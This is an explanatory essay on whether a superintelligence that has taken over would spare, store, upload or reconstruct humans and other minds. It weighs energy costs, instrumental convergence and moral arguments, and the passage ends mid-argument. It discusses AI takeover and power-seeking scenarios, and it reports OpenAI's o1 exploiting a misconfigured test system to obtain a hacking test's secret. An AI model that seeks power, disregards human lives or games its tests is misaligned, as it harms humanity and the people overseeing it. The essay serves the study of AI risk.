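# Would a superintelligence have reason to preserve, rescue or simulate other minds?

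## The question and the ideas it depends on

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would happen to humans and other conscious beings if a superintelligence took control of the Earth. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at every task that matters for gaining and using power. The usual worry is that such a system will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and will then carry out a takeover, gaining effectively all power over the Earth's future. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, excludes from his definition of takeover any power that humans sell to an AI under a bargain that the AI largely honours, so humans would have no such bargain to rely on after a takeover in his sense.

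Suppose this has happened. Some writers think the AI would have a reason to keep other minds in existence. They argue that sparing humans would take few of its resources, or that a very intelligent mind would see that it ought to spare them. They also argue that the AI would be curious about people, find them useful, want a good reputation among other civilisations, or suspect that someone is testing it inside a simulation. Others expect an AI without human values to destroy everyone, though without malice. The minds at stake include those of animals and possibly digital minds. Whether the AI is conscious is a separate question, because it could preserve or destroy other minds either way.

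### Four ways to keep a mind in existence

The claim that a misaligned AI "might not kill everyone" covers at least four different acts: leaving living beings alone, storing a record of them, running them as uploads (minds copied from brains and run on computers), and reconstructing those who have already died. People who hear it may therefore picture anything from families living ordinary lives on Earth to brain scans on a hard drive.

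An AI could leave living beings alone to different degrees. It could preserve the whole Earth, or, as Greenblatt points out, it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. At best, people would carry on with their lives and plans much as before, and at worst they would survive in what *John Clark Levin's Shortform* calls "zoo-like conditions of total disempowerment". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, describe further possibilities in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might edit humans to suit its taste, much as a conservationist with enough power might remove the cruellest parasites from nature. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly those values came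 to fit. Being left alone would also do little good for many wild animals, which would still suffer from things like parasites.

A stored record has no experiences, so the value of storing it depends on what happens later. It might never be run, it might pass to someone who would run it cruelly, or it might not contain enough to bring anyone back. Andrew McKenzie, Emil Kendziorra and a colleague asked 312 neuroscientists about the last of these risks. The typical respondent gave a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and could eventually be uploaded, according to the summary in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*. Most respondents believed that memory has a physical basis but agreed little on what that basis is, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*.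 One researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute argues that simulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and imaging of the whole organism as it behaves. A superintelligence would presumably have better scanners than anyone has now, but it could still discard essential information, especially if it cared only a little about getting the record right.

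The philosopher David Chalmers separates two further questions about running people as uploads, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. On the first, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes biological theories, on which no nonbiological system can be conscious, from functionalist theories, on which the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards functionalism, and his main argument is a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace a brain's neurons one at a time, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes, so she goes on reporting that she is conscious. Her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron or something smaller would have made all the difference, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she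 might lose colour or sound from her experience while sincerely believing that nothing had changed, which he also finds hard to accept. He concludes that her consciousness most plausibly stays, and that a full upload would have it as well. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever each neuron does.

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the original person. Chalmers notes that a molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same conscious states as the original, but if someone killed the original, that person would be dead even though the twin survived. On what he calls the pessimistic view, destroying a brain to make an upload likewise kills the person and leaves a twin, while on the optimistic view the person survives as the upload. Chalmers leans towards the optimistic view but says he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure. If an AI destructively scanned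 everyone and ran the copies, whether it had saved or killed humanity would depend on which view is right. Greenblatt handles the problem through consent. He counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not be fine with it on reflection, and he includes people who would object because of how their lives went afterwards. In one bad outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, an AI digitises every brain, puts the results in a simulated environment and then ignores them, and the first few people to master the environment rule it as dictators until the stars burn out.

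Reconstructing the dead raises the same problems. When the AI has a good brain scan, the main difference from ordinary uploading is the delay, as Chalmers (2014) notes in *Uploading*. When it has only letters, photographs and other people's recollections, the evidence determines much less of the original mind. Instead of bringing the dead person back to life, the AI might then create a new person who only resembles them, with the same name and some of the same memories. Reconstruction would also take deliberate effort, and Chalmers doubts whether even humanity's own successors would want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived.

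### Final goals and instrumental reasons

An agent can keep something in existence because it wants that thing for its own sake or because the thing serves another goal. What an agent wants for its own sake is called a final goal, and a reason to do something because it serves another goal is called an instrumental reason. Most people file tax returns for an instrumental reason, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they want. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have an instrumental reason to acquire computers, but no use for one that could not help with the calculation.

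The tax return and the pi calculator both come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses that most later writers on the subject either build on or attack. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He allows a few exceptions: a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build, so it cannot show that a superintelligence would lack concern for others. But if it is true, we cannot infer that an AI will care about other minds simply because it is so intelligent. Some writers disagree. *The Evolutionary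 Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, rejects any absolute separation between intelligence and values, and therefore dismisses the well-known story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

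The last entry matters most for other minds, because their bodies and their planet are resources. Bostrom argues that even an AI with no rivals would have reason to acquire more than a modest supply. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from other stars to build defences around that planet and computers to plan for it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend more resources checking the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if the AI gave up nothing it valued by checking, it would have no reason to stop.

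In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the thesis on the grounds that agents won't necessarily do what would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. To show that AIs would disempower humanity for the sake of power, one must also show that they lack any comparable scruples, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to do this.

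In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. He models an agent whose final goals an observer knows nothing about, and represents that ignorance by drawing the goals at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. He finds that the claim often predicts little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

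An AI that has already taken over is an agent of that sort, so Tarsney's result supports Bostrom on this point. But it does not answer Thorstad's objection, because training an AI on human writing and human feedback is very different from drawing its goals at random, and may or may not leave it with scruples about other minds.

### What a completely indifferent AI would do

An AI with no scruples might feel no hatred for humans or animals but also not value them, either for their own sake or as a means to anything else. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that such an AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth rather than ignore it, and gives several independent reasons.

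Soares starts from other uses for matter and energy. Living things contain energy, and an AI that burned them for fuel could think or build a little sooner. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he has not checked the figure for years. An AI with large ambitions would value speed because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. It could use every source that yields more energy than collecting it requires, including the Earth's surface, even though the Sun and the asteroids hold far more.

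Life would also die as a side effect of the AI's industry. If the AI enclosed the Sun in machinery to capture its light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate first.

People who have built one superintelligence could also build a rival, which might be a real threat to the first even though its makers were not. The first AI could try to watch everyone closely enough to prevent this, but Soares thinks it would find dismantling humanity easier. Bostrom makes much the same point in a footnote, saying that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources.

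An indifferent AI gives living things a value of exactly zero, so any gain outweighs it. The argument therefore holds even though some of these reasons look weak on their own. For example, the energy in the biosphere is trivial to an AI that can mine the solar system.

The argument is just as sensitive in the other direction. Christiano replied to Soares that sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even slight care might be enough to save them. Slight care here means a real motive, but one only strong enough for the AI to give up a tiny share of its resources.

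Soares does not claim to have ruled that out. After readers objected, he clarified that his argument covers only an AI that is utterly indifferent, and that the claim that everyone will probably die also requires the premise that AIs are unlikely to care at all. He believes this premise but defends it elsewhere. He also grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states to sell to aliens, which would be an instrumental reason to store a record. Greenblatt is much more hopeful than Soares about human survival, but he agrees that all humans would die if the AIs had effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them.

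Anyone who expects other minds to survive has to explain why a superintelligence would want to preserve them. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the car arrived. Those that remain are there because some people like having them around.

### Three questions for every argument

Any argument that a superintelligence would preserve, rescue or simulate other minds raises three questions. What motive does the argument assume the AI already has? How likely is an AI to have that motive? Would those minds fare well if the AI acted on it?

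The motive may be a final goal, such as a wish that conscious beings should flourish, or an instrumental reason, such as the hope of selling brain scans. Instrumental reasons can lapse. Bostrom imagines an AI that cooperates with humans to calculate more digits of pi, but turns on them as soon as it expects to calculate more by destroying them. Many instrumental reasons also depend on a further belief, such as that brain scans have buyers, and an argument based on them is only as secure as that belief.

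A motive might come from intelligence itself, from training, or from the AI's situation among other powerful agents, and how likely it is depends on which. In *Losing the Future*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something "actively wants it to be there". In their view, a skill that is useful for many goals might appear without anyone wanting it for its own sake, but happy humans would not.

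The last question is the easiest to forget, because "the AI cares about them" sounds like good news. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI has a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might keep people apart for their own protection and let most of them ruin their minds with badly chosen wishes. Or it might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because these worms are the most numerous animals.

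## Calculations of what it would cost to keep other minds in existence

Christiano suggests that an AI might save humanity even if it cared about us only slightly, but this depends on how little it would have to give up to do so. The energy it would give up is the easiest part to calculate, though probably not the largest.

### The energy that people and the Earth use

Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and has to decide whether to leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The gap would therefore cost the AI this share of the Sun's output:

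r² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky gives the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

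Keeping people alive takes far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky points out, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. This is between four and five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The figure covers only the energy people get from their food, and growing food wastes most of the light. Even if farms captured only 1% of the light that fell on them, the total would be 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Machinery would add little, since Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts.

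Keeping wild animals alive takes more energy than keeping humans alive, because most of them depend on plants that need sunlight across the land and oceans. An AI that wanted to preserve them where they live would have to give up nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 200,000 times the energy human bodies use.

### Why lost time may cost more than energy

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that the quickest way for an AI to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. To spare humans, the AI would have to build more slowly or start somewhere less convenient, such as Mars. The delay matters because galaxies keep passing out of reach, as Soares noted. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light or a spacecraft that leaves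 now can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

Ord calculates that this distance is now 16.5 billion light years and that, with the expansion of space factored out, it shrinks by about one light year a year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the volume shrinks by three times the fraction that the radius does, or one part in 5.5 billion a year. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. The number of stars within reach is very uncertain. Ord puts it between 10²¹ and 10²³, while *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

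Ord estimates that thousands of stars move out of reach every second. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that planned to colonise everything within reach would therefore lose over a trillion times as much power by waiting one second as by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

These losses are tiny, though, as a share of everything within reach. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Ord sees little reason to rush, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of setting out safely by one part in five billion. He gave the same rate in an earlier book, *The precipice* (2020), and argued that the relative loss is what matters. Matolcsi adds that a sensible AI might want to pause anyway, to make sure it will not lose control of the probes it sends out. Humans could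 then go on living on Earth while the AI thought and built elsewhere, with almost no further loss to the AI.

An AI would lose more by delaying if alien civilisations were expanding towards us, because each year of delay would let them claim space that it could have had. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would have conquered the Earth already. He infers that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources, which is 50 times Ord's rate.

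Even this figure is slightly too low on the worst assumptions. Suppose that rivals 100 million light years away in every direction set out when the AI does, travel at nearly the speed of light and meet it halfway. A year's delay would then take half a light year off the sphere's 50-million-light-year radius, and about three parts in a hundred million off its volume. Astronomers might get little warning of such rivals because, as Ord shows, a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it.

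Ord's rate also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeping a constant density. Data from DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, hint that it may be weakening. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, combining the data with observations of exploding stars gives a signal of between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue of stars used. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery, and a fuller analysis should appear in 2027. If the expansion stopped accelerating, more galaxies might stay within reach, and the AI would lose less by waiting. If the expansion reversed, the AI would have to act before the universe collapsed, though Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a reversal as a remote possibility.

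Greenblatt guesses that sparing humans would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of its long-run resources, which fits Greenblatt's view that the total loss is probably well below a billionth. At Matolcsi's upper figure, a month's delay would lose almost a billionth and a year's delay ten billionths. The one-month estimate is the least certain of these figures, because Greenblatt did not base it on a model of the AI's industry.

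The same month's delay could be a far greater loss for some AIs, such as the impatient ones Greenblatt mentions. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the year before would treat the delay as a loss of about 0.4% of everything, some 250 million times the loss at Ord's rate. He notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans. He also worries about races between AIs. If several were competing and each could double its industry every year, one that paused for a month would end up about 6% smaller than a rival that did not. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but they might be unable to coordinate.

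### Bodies, shelters and uploads

The resources needed also depend on what the AI keeps. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping humans physically alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or even less. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, so the estimate assumes that the AI can scan everyone without delaying its factories for long.

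An AI that barely cared about humans might choose the option that used the fewest resources, which many people would regard as death. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt said that keeping humans physically alive doesn't take many more resources, and that he expects much of the effort to save them to come from a wish to satisfy their preferences. On his figures, preserving the Earth could take a thousand times as much as keeping only uploads, but either would use a very small share of the available resources.

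The computing power and memory an upload would need depend on how much of the brain's detail a computer has to reproduce. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, made order-of-magnitude guesses for several levels of detail. A model in which neurons simply exchange electrical spikes would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second and 10,000 terabytes of memory for one brain. Storing everyone alive at that level would take a little under 10²⁶ bytes. A detailed model of the electrical activity inside each neuron would need about 10²² operations a second, and a model of the random behaviour of single molecules about 10⁴³.

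With present computers, uploads would use more energy than bodies do. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022 while drawing about 20 megawatts, as much power as 200,000 human bodies use. Greenblatt's ranking therefore relies on much more efficient hardware. A superintelligence could plausibly build such hardware, since a living brain needs only about 20 watts.

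An AI could save more energy by storing people and running them much later. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing as it can now. He warns that hardware might not work reliably in such cold, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

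Simulating the whole of human history might also take little computing time. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He thought that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, which would let it finish in at most a millionth of a second. But he assumed that one brain needs no more than about 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the behaviour of single molecules mattered, running one brain would take ten such computers.

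Keeping people alive in biological bodies can seem wasteful by comparison. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes assumed that an AI could get at least 10³⁵ operations a second from a kilogram of matter, and that a person needs a hundred times their own weight to live in minimal comfort. In one second, the matter supporting that person could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equated to three billion years of work by all the computers that now exist. The commenter concluded that this ruled out any survival in a biological body. The computing speed is speculative, however, and even if it is right, eight billion people at eight tonnes each would use only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that cared slightly about people might consider either the share of its resources they used or the absolute amount, depending on what form its care took.

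### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky accepts that leaving the Earth its sunlight would take little from the AI, but denies that this is any reason to expect the AI to do it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77.18 is of that fortune, yet Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he was broke, he would probably never fund any particular purpose you had in mind, because he would run out before his three-billionth payment and there are far more than three billion things he could spend the money on.

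Yudkowsky uses the comparison to answer a claim he attributes to people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. It works against that claim because an indifferent AI would lose some energy and gain nothing by leaving a gap in its collectors, however large the rest of the solar system is. He also rejects the reply that humans could pay for their sunlight, because the AI might get whatever humans had to sell more cheaply elsewhere.

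But the comparison cannot show that an AI would have no interest in what lives on the Earth. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says he isn't accusing Arnault of never having done any good. An AI that wanted living humans could spare them some light as easily as Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one.

The Earth might also survive an AI that did not care about us if the AI stopped at using a few gigawatts, because it would then have no reason to block our sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks developers would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an energetic successor.

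He illustrates this kind of drive with a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret text that o1 had been told to find. This is good evidence that o1 was persistent at a task it had been given, but weaker evidence that an AI would still want energy after finishing its task. Competition between developers seems to me a stronger reason to expect at least one very ambitious AI.

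Greenblatt similarly expects rapid industrial growth if even some powerful AIs want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

Once an AI has some motive to spare humans, the amount of resources required matters a great deal. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them could accept about five years' delay at Ord's rate, but only about five weeks at Matolcsi's upper figure. An AI willing to give up nothing would accept no delay. Yudkowsky remarks that if something did want to keep humans alive, it would not even need a large solar system, because a small fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth would be enough.

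## Philosophical arguments that intelligence leads to concern for other minds

Sparing humans would take so few resources that a slight motive might be enough, but a superintelligence would still need one. Some philosophers think intelligence itself would lead to such a motive. If they are right, it matters much less whether developers manage to give an AI human values, because the AI would work out for itself that other minds deserve protection. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that a happy future "doesn't come free, packaged with any sufficiently smart mind".

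### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

According to moral realism, some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, just as the Earth is round whatever anyone thinks about it. A superintelligence would be much better than humans at discovering facts, which suggests the following argument:

1. There are objective moral facts, including the fact that it is wrong to destroy other minds without a very good reason.
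2. A superintelligence would discover these facts.
3. Any agent that judges an act to be wrong has a motive not to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have a motive not to destroy other minds.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines a version of this argument that he finds in Olle Häggström's work. He reports that in a large 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, while 45% favoured externalism, which denies this. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would be both realists and internalists. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

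The weakest premise is that judging an act wrong gives an agent a motive not to do it. Michael Smith defends a qualified form of this claim in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* quotes his formulation, which holds that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational". Suppose a woman judges that she ought to visit her sick father but feels no inclination to go. Smith would say that her practical reasoning has gone wrong, perhaps because she is depressed.

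The externalist David Brink replies that we can easily imagine an amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgements but doesn't care about them. According to *Michael Smith and Moral Motivation* (2008), he objects that internalism makes such a person "conceptually impossible". Brink can still explain why most people care about doing right, because he thinks sympathy may be a common human trait. If he is right, an AI without sympathy could know every moral fact and not act on any of them.

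Timothy Williamson defends a realist and externalist account in his 2025 book *Good as Usual*. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) questions whether knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. In Clarke-Doane's view, only some non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. Non-cognitivists usually deny that moral judgements state facts. So the philosophers who can most easily explain why moral judgements guide action mostly think there are no moral facts for a superintelligence to discover.

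Smith's view would also give humans less protection than it first seems to. An AI that knew it was doing wrong and didn't care would be irrational in his sense, but it might be no less dangerous. Bostrom says, in a passage that *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes, that an agent could be faultless at choosing means to its ends while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. An AI without that faculty could still be far better than humans at gaining and using power.

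Dung grants a stronger form of internalism, with no exception for irrational agents, and argues that even this doesn't help, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how a clever mind will behave. Strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well, but they say that her statements about right and wrong are not genuine moral judgements. They would say the same about an AI that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

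A defender of the argument might answer that such an AI would not really have discovered the moral facts. But then we would need a reason to think that an AI good at physics, strategy and persuasion would also discover them in this demanding sense.

Peter Railton, as discussed by Dung, suggests that sensitivity to ethical features may develop together with other kinds of learning, and points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If so, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be at least as able as humans to ask whether its goals are sensible. Dung replies that an AI might be able to change its goal but have no motive to. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them.

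People sometimes change what they want most, but Dung suspects that AIs are different because training may fix their goals separately from their reasoning. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more of some reward. Some systems trained this way to play video games have become very good at collecting points through useless behavior, such as moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether training on such a meaningless reward could produce the full abilities of a superintelligence. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* suggests that comprehensive understanding and the formation of values may be inseparable. But much of its case rests on values that AIs learn from human text, and those come from the training data, not from intelligence alone.

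A more defensible version of the argument claims only that judging an act wrong always produces some motive to avoid it, which other goals can outweigh. Dung thinks this is too weak to ensure that a superintelligence would behave morally, and in general he is right. But a weak motive might be enough for something as easy as sparing humans.

What happens to humans would then depend on the moral facts. Dung notes in a footnote that a morally good superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and he thinks we probably ought not to resist it in that case.

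### Understanding suffering from within

The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will one day abolish suffering, thinks that one kind of knowledge does guarantee a motive. People who have been blind from birth can learn how light and eyes work but not what it is like to see. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a mind that knew all of physics but not what pain is like would be ignorant in the same way. A mind that understood both the physical world and every conscious being's point of view would have what he calls "full-spectrum superintelligence". His argument runs roughly as follows:

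1. A superintelligence is not ignorant of any basic feature of the world.
2. What conscious beings feel is a basic feature of the world.
3. To understand a feeling fully, one must feel it as if it were one's own.
4. Anyone who feels suffering as their own wants to end it.
5. So a superintelligence would want to end the suffering of all the conscious beings it could reach.

In an interview quoted in *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016), Pearce says the first premise is true by definition. He bases the third on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. For the fourth, *The Biointelligence Explosion* gives the example of someone who pulls a hand out of a fire without first asking whether an "ought" can follow from an "is". Pearce doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense.

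But an AI might understand other minds without feeling anything. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can predict what a patient with one will do and say, and can treat the patient. A superintelligence might likewise predict and manipulate everyone on Earth. The third premise therefore looks the weakest if "understanding" means what an AI would need to take over.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the same work, Pearce accepts that a machine without feelings would not care about anyone. Its programmers could have it fill the universe with bliss or with misery, and it would have no insight into either. But he doubts that ordinary digital computers can be conscious, and expects this to put them at a disadvantage. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he argues that an unfeeling AI trying to predict people from the physics of their brains would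 need longer than the age of the universe. He concedes that simple regularities are enough to predict much human behaviour, and that his case for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive". Language models have since learned to hold fluent conversations from patterns in text, without calculating the physics of anyone's brain.

Qualia Computing's author, whose website published the excerpt, concedes even more in a comment beneath it, saying that an AI without feelings could take over the world but would not count as a full-spectrum superintelligence because it could not explore conscious experience. That means Pearce's argument offers no reassurance about the AI that people worry about most. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might well not be conscious in the ways that matter.

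A conscious AI might not feel other people's suffering either. In another comment on the excerpt, Gordon Worley objects that Pearce expects an AI to understand others as humans do, with the same machinery it uses to understand itself. An AI that used separate machinery might have no empathy. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) raises the possibility of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings inside its own mind and abuses them. The paper compares this to a method actor whose inner characters suffer without causing the actor any discomfort. If an AI's models of people worked like that, the models would feel pain while the part of the AI that made decisions felt none. Making the models more accurate could then increase suffering without making the AI kinder.

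Pearce argues that one can represent another mind more or less fully, and that sociopaths, who know that their victims suffer but don't care, do so incompletely. They don't grasp the pain as the victim does, and nobody who felt it as their own could go around "wantonly hurting" people. He thinks most people have a milder form of the same defect, and that by the standards of a future superintelligence "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths". Sadists are a harder case for Pearce, because they may know very well how much their victims suffer and enjoy it for that reason. He would presumably say that they also lack full understanding, since they would not enjoy the suffering if they fully understood it.

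This answer makes the argument much less informative. If fully understanding suffering requires wanting to stop it, then full understanding includes concern by definition, much as strong internalism makes genuine moral judgements motivating by definition. An AI could know enough to control people without fully understanding suffering in this sense.

Even an AI that felt everyone's pain might not help them. People accept their own pain at the dentist's or in a marathon for the sake of something they want more, and an AI might do the same. It could also stop feeling people's pain without helping them, by switching off its own empathy or by killing them.

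Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating apes like us to go on living in our present form, and he suggests that it might turn each of us into "a blissful smart angel". In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he considers a superintelligence that is a classical utilitarian and so aims to maximize total happiness. It might convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", a fairly uniform substance that produces as much bliss as possible. Pearce observes that this would mean the extinction of intelligent life. He is not sure it would happen, partly because he doesn't know how a superintelligence would weigh the intensity of bliss against its quantity.

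### If the boundaries between persons are unreal

People usually care more about their own pain than about a stranger's. Pearce thinks evolution gave us a delusion that the world centres on ourselves, and the author of Qualia Computing draws a further conclusion in the comments. Most people believe that each of us is a separate subject who lasts for one lifetime, a view that the author calls "closed individualism". A superintelligence would see through this view and, if it was rational, would aim at the well-being of all conscious beings. The argument can be put like this:

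1. A superintelligence would want to promote its own welfare.
2. No deep boundary separates one conscious being from another.
3. A superintelligence would know this.
4. So it would want to promote the welfare of every conscious being as if it were its own.

One way to support the second premise is open individualism, the view that there is only one subject, who has every experience that anyone has. Few philosophers accept this view, which implies that a stranger's toothache is as much yours as a toothache you will have next year.

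Derek Parfit defended a less extreme view, reductionism, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He held that a person's existence consists only in a body, a brain and a connected series of thoughts and experiences. Suppose a surgeon transplants each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories and character. Each is connected to you about as closely as you will be to yourself tomorrow, but they cannot both be you, since they are two people. Parfit concluded that these psychological connections matter, rather than identity. He found this liberating and said it made him care less about his own future and death and more about other people.

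An AI that agreed with Parfit might not react as he did. Its closest psychological connections would be with its own copies and successors, and it might have very few with any human. Bostrom and Shulman note that copies of an AI could be more closely related to each other than a person is to their much younger self. The AI might therefore extend its concern only to its copies. It might also just care less about its own future. Parfit took seriously the view that, if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own future.

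Open individualism, the view that everyone is the same subject of experience, would give an AI reason to care about humans, but it might also make their deaths seem less important. If that subject goes on living in other bodies, killing one person ends only part of its experience. An AI that believed this might replace eight billion human lives with happier ones and see the change as an improvement for the same subject.

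The first premise is the most doubtful, because an AI need not want its own welfare. The AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi places no value on feeling well. If it became convinced that it and humans were the same subject, it would conclude that much of itself was not calculating pi, but it would still have no reason to make anyone happier. The argument could only affect an AI whose training had led it to value its own good experiences for their own sake.

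### Moral uncertainty and irreversible acts

An AI might hesitate to destroy other minds even if it had not decided that this was wrong. Doubt could be enough:

1. The AI wants to act rightly, whatever that turns out to require.
2. It cannot be certain that destroying other minds is permissible.
3. It could not undo their destruction, but it could spare them now and still change its mind later.
4. Sparing them for now would take very few of its resources.
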